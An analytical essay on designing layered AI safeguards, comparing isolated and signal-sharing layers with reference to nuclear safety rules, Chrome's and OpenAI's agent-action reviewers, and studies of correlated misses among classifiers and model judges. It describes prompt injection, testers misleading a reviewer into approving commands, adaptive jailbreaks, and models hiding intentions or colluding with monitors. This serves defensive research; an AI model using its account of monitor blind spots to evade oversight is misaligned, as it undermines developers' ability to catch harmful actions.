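Process safety was developed to handle accidental failures, such as stuck gauges and tired operators' mistakes, but attackers choose when to strike. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point, making unrelated weaknesses fail together. A capable enough attacker might get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would have been a better defense. Process engineers now have to consider attackers too, since the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security assessment of safety systems (Control Global, *Secure the SIS*, 2017).

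This objection defeats the idea that ten layers give a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure, but it is less damaging to the case for separation. OscarD accepts that less correlated layers can still delay attackers, make them work harder and alert the defender. Suppose each of two layers passes 10% of an attacker's variations on a request. The attacker needs about 10 attempts on average if both layers pass the same variations, and about 100 if the layers are independent. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can combine the tricks that beat each one, may need only about 20. A system with separate layers should therefore not reveal which layer blocked a request.

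The additional attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack, but only if something counts them. If each layer keeps no record of what it has blocked, the service still delays the attacker but loses most of the warning. On this point, the best reply to the adversary objection requires a little signal sharing.

### What separation costs in detection

Isolating layers discards evidence, as advocates of pooling object, but it can be worth that loss for attacks that each layer can detect on its own. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks, and linking them would raise β, the share of each layer's misses that come from a common cause, from 1% to 10%. The joint miss rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.11%. To offset this, the shared information would have to cut each layer's own miss rate from 1% to about 0.2%, which is a large improvement to expect from a few additional flags.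 But the calculation depends on how much a link raises β, and an advocate of pooling could reasonably assume a much smaller increase.

The multiplication argument doesn't help with attacks that show up only across many requests. If every layer judges one request at a time, no layer has the evidence to detect these attacks, so each may miss nearly 100% of them. Multiplying those miss rates still gives nearly 100%, even if the layers are independent.

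The best approach is to give the layers the data they need but keep their judgements separate. A provider could give one monitor its own copy of the records, a different underlying model and its own staff, and have it reach a verdict without the other layers' scores. The monitor could then detect a plan spread over several conversations, and a mistake in the classifier would not directly affect its verdict. This costs more than reusing the other layers' results, and somebody still has to store the records.

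Even Creef, who wants to reverse the trend towards integration, would let control and safety systems share data if they had fewer coupling factors. Emerson, which sells integrated systems, says its safety system sends information to the control system, but information from the control system does not alter the safety functions. Nuclear regulators have similar rules for communication between a reactor's safety divisions.

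## The case for sharing only limited, one-way signals

A middle position between pooling and isolation is to let layers send each other signals, provided that no layer needs those signals to do its own job and no layer can switch another off. This is meant to gain some of the extra detection that pooling offers while limiting the damage a faulty or hijacked layer can do to the rest. Nuclear regulators have detailed rules of this kind, because a reactor's safety computers have to compare results without being able to disable one another.

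### How a reactor's safety divisions communicate

A nuclear plant has several safety divisions, duplicate sets of equipment with separate power supplies. Each can detect trouble and signal for a shutdown. US regulations require these systems to meet IEEE 603, an engineering standard that requires the divisions to be independent of one another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained how digital systems can meet this requirement in its interim guidance, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009). It has since closed that guidance and incorporated it into Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in July 2023.

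Under the 2009 guidance, each division must be able to do its job without outside information, and outside signals must not block or delay that job. The protection against those signals must be inside the receiving division, so that it still works when the sender has a software fault.

The NRC makes an exception for voting. Each division sends a vote on whether to shut the reactor down, and voting logic combines the votes. In a common arrangement with four divisions, two votes for shutdown are enough. The divisions pool only their verdicts, as in the "at least two flag it" rule for AI classifiers, which needs only a yes or no from each layer.

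Every message between divisions has the same fields in the same order. The sender repeats the full set of data at regular intervals even if nothing has changed, and the receiver must not act on a message it doesn't recognise. A separate processor handles communication and puts incoming data in a shared memory, where the safety processor reads it. The safety processor must finish its work on time even if it can't access that memory, and no message from outside may make it jump to a different set of instructions.

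The NRC allows safety systems to communicate in both directions, even with the plant's ordinary equipment, as long as that equipment can't interfere with safety. For example, an operator's ordinary workstation may send commands to a safety valve, but only through a priority module, which passes on the most important of any conflicting commands. A safety command that puts the valve in its safe position overrides all others. The workstation can never suppress a safety function, and can bypass one only if the safety division itself has determined that this is acceptable.

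Comparing sensor readings across divisions can reveal a faulty sensor. The NRC wants equipment outside the safety system to do this, because doing it inside would make the safety software more complex and could let one division influence another.

The rules are strictest for changes to the safety software. While a division is running, hardwired circuits or an unplugged cable must prevent changes to its software. A maintenance workstation must be physically unable to change more than one division at a time, and the NRC does not accept a software lock for this purpose. A key switch offered similar protection at the plant the TRITON attackers entered, but only when staff left it in the right position.

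### What a data diode enforces

A data diode makes a link physically one-way. In the usual design, the sending side has only a light source, the receiving side has only a detector, and a single optical fibre joins them. An intruder who takes over the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the diode, whatever software they install. The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may have to send everything several times or add codes that let the receiver repair errors.

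A diode controls the direction of data but not its content. A diode that lets a safety system report to an office network protects the safety system from the network, but a false or malicious report can still reach the network.

Few links between AI safeguards could use a one-way data diode, because most layers have to return an answer. An action check, for example, is useless if its verdict can't reach the agent. The best candidate is the link that sends records from the layers to a central monitor. The monitor could send alerts to staff by another route.

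### Design rules for AI safeguards

The nuclear rules suggest five rules for AI services. The first is that layers should send fixed-format messages, such as a category, a severity and an account number, instead of free text. This protects any receiver that is a language model, which can mistake text in its input for an instruction. If a classifier's report quotes a malicious prompt, the prompt could influence the monitor that reads the report. The NRC's ban on messages that redirect a safety processor guards against a similar danger.

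A signal from one safeguard layer should be able to make another layer stricter but not more lenient. A monitor may apply more scrutiny when a classifier flags something, but it should not apply less when the classifier approves it. This keeps one layer's misses from causing misses in another. OpenAI's stricter refusals for high-risk accounts follow this rule as long as a low-risk rating doesn't make the model more permissive than its default.

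When the link is down, each layer should also keep making decisions using its own evidence and its normal threshold. If it blocked everything instead, an attacker could shut down the service by cutting the link, and if it allowed everything, the attacker could disable the layer the same way.

Separate credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The key that a classifier uses to send reports should not let anyone read the monitor's records or change its settings, just as one workstation should not be able to reprogram two reactor divisions at once.

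Finally, a central analyst, human or AI, should read everything but be unable to edit the layers. The analyst can find a plan spread over several conversations, and a mistaken analyst can't rewrite a classifier. OpenAI already monitors everything Astra does with tools inside the company, and the monitor pages staff who can stop the work.

A small calculation shows how the first three rules work together. Suppose two layers with independent errors each score every request against two thresholds. In each layer, 30% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones score above the upper threshold, while 60% and 2% score above the lower one. Each layer blocks any request above its upper threshold. It also flags any request above its lower threshold to the other layer, which then uses its own lower threshold to decide whether to block that request.

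| Situation | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The link is down | 51% | 0.20% |
| The link works | 60% | 0.24% |
| An attacker disables one layer | 30% | 0.10% |
| An attacker makes one layer flag everything and block nothing | 60% | 2% |

With the flags, the service blocks nine more of every hundred harmful requests, but also four more of every ten thousand harmless ones. An attacker who controls one layer can't push the other's catch rate below the 30% it achieves alone, but can make it block twenty times as many harmless requests as it would alone.

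### Google's check on Chrome's agent

Google uses some of these ideas in Chrome, which has an AI agent that can act on websites for the user. The agent's planning model has to read web pages, so it is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a page or a product review. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the planner proposes.

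If a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, the planner reads the shop's page and proposes adding one to the cart. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes it and gives the planner feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

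Text hidden in the page therefore can't reach the critic directly, but it might still reach it indirectly, through a proposal written by a planner that the page has misled. Google also built both models on Gemini, so they may share blind spots despite the narrow link between them.

Other checks limit what a misled planner can do. Separate gating functions, which also don't see the untrusted pages, decide which sites are relevant to the task, and the planner can't add a site without their approval. The planner also has no direct access to the user's stored passwords, an example of separate credentials. The design is promising, but its effect is hard to judge because Parker gives no miss rate for the critic.

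### OpenAI's check on its agents

OpenAI gives its reviewer much more to read. In September 2026 the company launched dots, which CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* describes as agents for jobs such as arranging travel and debugging computer systems. Each dot is always on and has its own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among their protections.

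OpenAI has described the inputs to a similar check, auto-review, though the dots check may differ. OpenAI built auto-review for its coding agent Codex and also uses it on persistent agents that it runs itself. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. When an action would go beyond those limits, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing information without changing anything, but rarely does.

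This context helps the reviewer decide whether the user wanted a risky action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 and denied 7. The agent then found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection and 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by doing something irreversible.

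But tool outputs can include text that an attacker wrote, so the reviewer is more exposed than Chrome's critic. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The reviewer also departs from the tighten-only rule, because its approval lets an action leave the sandbox. OpenAI limits the danger by leaving the sandbox's settings unchanged. The current version also ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry of the same action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse, much as a reactor division must permit its own bypass.

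### Where limited signals fall short

Narrow messages discard context that a layer may need. Chrome's critic might approve a purchase that appears to match the user's request because it does not receive the page text describing a different product. Auto-review receives more context, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that strategically hides its intentions could still write a request that looks harmless. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the agent's chain of thought.

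More detailed ratings can recover part of the loss. In the calculation above, flags are 30 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones overall (60% against 2%), but the ratio is 300 for scores above the upper threshold and about 16 for scores between the two thresholds. A message with three levels instead of two would preserve this difference and still contain no free text. The central analyst would still need the full records, because a rating can't describe a plan spread over five conversations.

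Under the tighten-only rule, a clean result from one layer cannot excuse a weak flag from another. Full pooling allows this, which spares many honest users. The rule's restrictions can also accumulate. At MangoApps, a workplace software company, after three rejected actions within 30 days, a person must approve every agent action in that area of work. The rule can add this requirement but never remove it. If false alarms randomly tightened the controls on 1% of honest accounts each month and those controls were never relaxed, about 30% of honest accounts would be under tighter controls after three years.

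The obvious remedy is to let each restriction expire. If restrictions lasted a month, only about 1% of honest accounts would be restricted at any given time. The receiving layer could set the expiry date itself, so no outside signal would loosen its restrictions, although a patient attacker could also wait a month. Without expiry or similar relief, users may loosen the controls themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests push people to turn off the sandbox or write overly broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

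Tightening isn't always safe, either. The NRC gives the example of a valve in a reactor's emergency water supply that must be open in some circumstances and closed in others. The NRC wants experts on the plant's systems to review the priorities for such valves. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could leave it unusable, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss poisons could fail a parent whose child has swallowed one. AI developers would also need to decide the priorities for each type of action.

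The central analyst is also a valuable target. An intruder there could read customers' data, learn what each layer misses and hide alerts from staff without changing any of the layers. Keeping fewer records in one place would reduce this risk. For customers who want zero data retention, OpenAI plans to leave the records in encrypted storage that the customer controls. OpenAI would see only the category and severity of each alert unless the customer shares more. This would limit what an intruder at OpenAI could steal, but it would also give OpenAI's investigators less information.

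## Do AI safeguards already fail together?

How much isolation can help depends on how often isolated layers miss the same attacks. Two 2026 studies measured how often AI safeguards miss the same cases, one using commands proposed by AI agents and the other using harmful requests to chatbots. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, and their explanation fits much of the new evidence.

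### How correlation raises the joint miss rate

Suppose two layers check the same input, and they miss harmful cases at rates p₁ and p₂. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both layers would miss the same case if their misses were independent. In the second term, ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases.

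If each layer misses 10% of harmful cases, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%. The share of harmful cases that both layers miss is 1% at ρ = 0 and about 5% at ρ = 0.45. So a moderate-sounding correlation lets through about five times as many harmful cases as the multiplication argument predicts, although the second layer still catches about half of the cases the first misses. For equally accurate layers that rarely miss, ρ is close to the β that reliability engineers use.

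The formula is exact, but ρ is easy to misread when one layer is much better than the other. If one layer misses 10% of cases and another misses 5%, both can miss the same case at most 5% of the time. Even at that maximum, when the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, ρ is only about 0.69 rather than 1.

### Rules and model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers that check an agent's action before it runs. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. No layer received another's verdict, so the test shows how often isolated layers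 fail together.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% (7 actions) did. Haiku also missed 10.5%. If its errors were independent of Opus's, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
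|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would miss as few cases as the real stack does:

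multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average here is the geometric mean. For Haiku and Opus the score is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. Two equally accurate layers that always failed together would score 1. Layers that differed in accuracy would score somewhat more than 1 even if their failures overlapped completely, so Yang reports that minimum beside each score.

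In the table, an action counts as caught if a layer blocks it or sends it to a person for review. If only blocks count, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth 1.65, less than the rules with a single judge.

Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and pairing it with another judge was equivalent to about 1.3 layers, the same as pairing two Claude models. The rules differ more fundamentally from all the judges because they match text without interpreting it.

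### Why the most accurate layer may add the least

A developer who adds the layer with the lowest miss rate can gain little protection if that layer mostly catches actions the existing layers already block. Yang reports that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the strict count, but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. All four judges already blocked almost all of the newly caught actions.

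By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had missed. Across the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted 9 such catches by the crude list, 22 by a fourth judge, and 86 by the full rule layer. These totals count some actions more than once. The full rules did far better than the crude list, so accuracy still matters, but it has to be accuracy on the cases that the other layers miss.

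The results also depended on whether a "review" verdict, which sends an action to a person, counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the best of any layer, if those count as catches, and an ordinary 9.8% if they don't. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges catches 21 more actions if reviews count and 13 more if they don't. Yang found five conclusions that depended on this choice, and in each case counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that most often deferred to a person.

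The right count depends on whether a person will examine the action and stop it. Yang's test had no human reviewers. A company with attentive reviewers could reasonably use the generous count, but the strict count would be closer for a company whose reviewers have a long backlog or approve nearly everything.

### How far Yang's result carries

The contrast between rules and judges held across several repetitions. In one, Yang fixed the exact version of each Claude model, which replaced Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, but pairs of judges still overlapped heavily in what they missed, and the rules still overlapped little with any judge. A layer's miss rate therefore seems less stable than the pattern of overlap.

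The 1.3% joint miss rate probably would not hold elsewhere. Yang also developed the rule layer, which was tuned on one of the three sets of actions. The rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and related systems, which the default rules did not target. Even if two layers' errors are independent, a layer that misses half of all attacks will also miss about half of the attacks that get past the other layer.

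On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's formal tests on the main data also failed to establish independence, so Yang can claim only to have detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on those actions.

Also, no attacker adapted to the layers. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them and then look for a version that also misled the judge.

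### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attackers. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot from 2023, and repeated the work on Llama 2 from the same year. The safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a classifier that checks prompts and replies
- two probes, which read different depths of the chatbot's activations
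- two filters that look for unnatural text
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that queries the chatbot with altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its replies

Automated attackers that knew which safeguard they faced then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that such an experiment could measure:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether an attacker who tailors a prompt to each safeguard can get the same harmful request past both.
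- **Shared misses:** whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the correlation formula describes.
- **The stack's own miss rate:** how often an attacker succeeds against the whole assembled stack.

How often two safeguards are vulnerable on the same request can differ a lot from how often the same prompt beats both. An attacker might get a request past a text filter with one wording and past a guard model with another. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that request, but each might catch the prompt that beat the other, so the stack could still stop both prompts.

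When the attacker tailored prompts to each safeguard, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but these correlations can't be attributed to weaknesses that the safeguards share. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times on the chatbot with no safeguard, and the results of those runs correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094.

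Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests. It was much easier to get the unprotected chatbot to answer some harmful requests than others, and the easier ones tended to succeed whichever safeguard was present. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation, or 83% by a second statistical method. On Llama 2, where attacks rarely succeeded, the adjustment removed only 34%.

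Shared misses were also misleading when safeguards blocked little or nothing. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 when tested on the same 800 adversarial prompts. Neither blocked any of the prompts, so in both cases the chatbot answered as if it had no safeguard. Two other safeguards blocked almost none. A developer who computed only the correlations might conclude that these layers were too similar, with the same blind spots, and miss that they blocked almost nothing.

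### What happens when the stack is assembled

A developer who has tested every safeguard alone might estimate the stack's miss rate by counting the requests that got past all of them. For the six safeguards without the guard model, this estimate was 47.3%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, 57.3% of the requests succeeded. The best of the six let 64.7% through alone, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as expected. None of the four pairs of safeguards they assembled did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama 2, the six safeguards together let 6.3% through, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

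The estimate for false positives was wrong by even more. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards together led to refusals on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that the chatbot had answered with each safeguard alone. Even if the safeguards' errors had been independent, the expected number of refusals would have been only 81. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

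The extra refusals probably arose because the layers altered the same conversation. The refusal-encouraging prompt changes the chatbot's instructions and the voting method changes the user's text, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. This happened even though no safeguard sent another a score or a flag. A developer who wants isolated layers would therefore have to control how each layer changes the shared conversation, as well as the messages between layers.

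These numbers are a poor guide to current services. Both chatbots are more than three years old, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected one because shared failures are hard to measure when attacks rarely succeed. On Llama 2, the three control correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range to serve as a baseline. The results also depended on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of one automated attacker's attempts and 19% of another's, although the second attacker tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

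The lessons about method should carry over better. A company can attack its unprotected model twice to measure how much correlation appears without safeguards, and it can test the finished stack by attacking it directly instead of multiplying the scores of its parts.

### Hard cases are enough to make layers fail together

Software engineers already had reason to expect that difficult requests would matter. N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the output, assumes that the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss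 the work with each other, then ran every version on a million test inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and every program was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. If each program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, eight or more would have failed together about twice in ten billion tests. The students also named very similar parts of the task as the hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

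Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Suppose each input has a difficulty, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions may fail independently on any given input, but over all inputs their joint failure rate is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

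The first term is the usual multiplication, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Variation in difficulty therefore makes the versions fail together more often than multiplication alone would suggest, even if the teams have no contact with each other.

The same calculation works for safeguards. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, and each of two layers misses 70% of the hard requests and 3.3% of the rest, or 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both layers miss 49% of the hard requests and 0.1% of the others. Their joint miss rate is about 5%, similar to the result for Haiku and Opus, even though the layers exchange no signals.

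Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how Yang scored difficulty and counted reviews. The rest might come from a shared weakness in how language models interpret actions, or from difficulty that the scores didn't capture. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed could separate these explanations.

The cause of joint misses matters when a company chooses a remedy, even though it doesn't change the total number of missed attacks, because a request can be hard for one kind of layer and easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that this can make simultaneous failures less likely. If each layer in the example above still found 10% of requests hard, but not the same requests, the joint miss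 rate would fall from 5% to about 0.6%, which is lower than if the layers failed independently. A plausible reading of Yang's results is that the judges and the rules found different actions hard, since the actions that misled the judges were not unusually hard for the rules.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

Most AI safeguards are language models, so they could fail together if models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs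 were different.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend counts against waiting for better models to make layers independent. Researchers in AI control, who plan for models that might deliberately act against their developers, also worry that a monitor built on the model it watches could share that model's blind spots or even cooperate with it.

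Adding more judges quickly stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

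9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

In this test, Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty, or up to about 14% with a finer division of the same items. This seems to conflict with Alotaibi and Ahmed's 71%, but Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by the attacker's success against the unprotected chatbot. A sentence that is easy for people could still mislead every language model, and Kohli's adjustment would not account for that difficulty.

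How much models overlap depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and 0.74 between those of Claude and Gemini alone. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares how models' responses drifted across 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while drift in most of the other models was closely correlated. These correlations don't measure missed attacks, so a company shouldn't use them to decide whether a Gemini monitor would catch what a Claude classifier misses.

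Even lowering the correlation between models may do little to reduce the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families on judging whether claims were true. They read the models' verdicts with probes and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

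This is because about half of the shared errors came from the first term of the correlation formula, the product of the two error rates, which switching families does not reduce. If the model from the other family is less accurate, its extra errors can cancel the benefit of using a different family. The rate of shared errors varied far more across individual pairs than across the averages, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

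Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept only the false claim, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. Safeguard developers might adapt it, but they would need pairs of requests in which exactly one is harmful, and such pairs are harder to write than statements about numbers.

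### Withholding signals and building differently

Yang's judges shared no signals, yet they missed the same actions several times as often as independent judges would have. Isolating them further could not have improved the result, but replacing one judge with the rules did.

Linking two layers can still increase the share of attacks that both miss. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, and showing one layer the other's verdict raises ρ, the correlation between their misses, by 0.1. For two similar layers that start at ρ = 0.45, the joint miss rate rises from about 5% to 6%. For two layers that start out independent, it rises from 1% to 1.9%. Both increases are 0.9 percentage points, but this nearly doubles the independent pair's joint miss rate. Replacing the similar pair with the independent one would lower the joint miss rate by about 4 points, more than four times as much as cutting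 the link.

Isolation therefore has the greatest relative benefit between layers that already work differently, such as a set of rules and a model judge. These layers also gain the most from pooling signals. Two judges that make the same mistakes gain less from either approach, and the developer would do better to spend the money on a different kind of layer.

Safeguard layers need to differ in which attacks they miss, and a layer's description may be a poor guide to that. Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later researchers found that the two work in much the same way. A rule layer is certainly different from a model judge, but it does little against attacks its designers never considered. The best new layer is one that catches the attacks the existing layers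 miss, and a developer can find it only by testing candidates on those attacks.

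## How much more does a layer catch when it sees what others see?

A developer can also catch more attacks by giving an existing layer more to read. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples of what a written set of rules allows and forbids. In the previous version, one classifier read only the user's prompt and another read only the model's output. Some attacks got past both because neither the prompt nor the output looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and output together.

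### Reading the answer with the question

The exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it. Anthropic built the classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, the same small model it had used for the input classifier, and did not train it specifically for the new task.

Anthropic then offered bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table compares the old pair, the exchange classifier and two later systems built on it.

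| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

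Red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate they did in the old pair, and it refused fewer requests in real traffic. But the counts are small, with 2 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and 13 in the old pair. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance.

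The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A larger problem for the comparison is that the old output classifier ran on a smaller model than Haiku. The exchange classifier therefore used a more capable model to check outputs, as well as more context, which is also why it needed 50% more compute.

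Chance becomes a less likely explanation when the two later systems, which also read whole exchanges, are included. The three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a gap that large would occur about one time in 22. However, the later systems used newer classifier models, and Anthropic had by then changed the bounties and replaced half of the questions.

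Anthropic also gave up a layer, since the two old classifiers ran on different models and either could block a reply that the other had passed. With only an exchange classifier, a single blind spot can let an attack through this part of the defence. The results suggest that the extra context helped more than the second layer did, but they don't show that a developer has to choose between them. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could run alongside an output classifier, which is the arrangement an advocate of isolation would want, but they didn't test it.

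### What a cascade cannot recover

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one, which decides what to block. This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer version of the larger classifier cut the cost to a third by itself, so the rest of the redesign cut the remaining cost by a little less than half.

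The cascade and the single exchange classifier had nearly identical vulnerability rates. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. The bounty results are therefore better for comparing the systems than for measuring how safe any of them is.

Two layers can run in parallel, where both read everything and either can block, or in a cascade, where the second reads only what the first flags and both must flag a request to block it. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. In parallel, they catch 99% of harmful requests and block about 2% of harmless ones. In a cascade, they catch 81% (90% × 90%) of harmful requests but block 0.01% of harmless ones.

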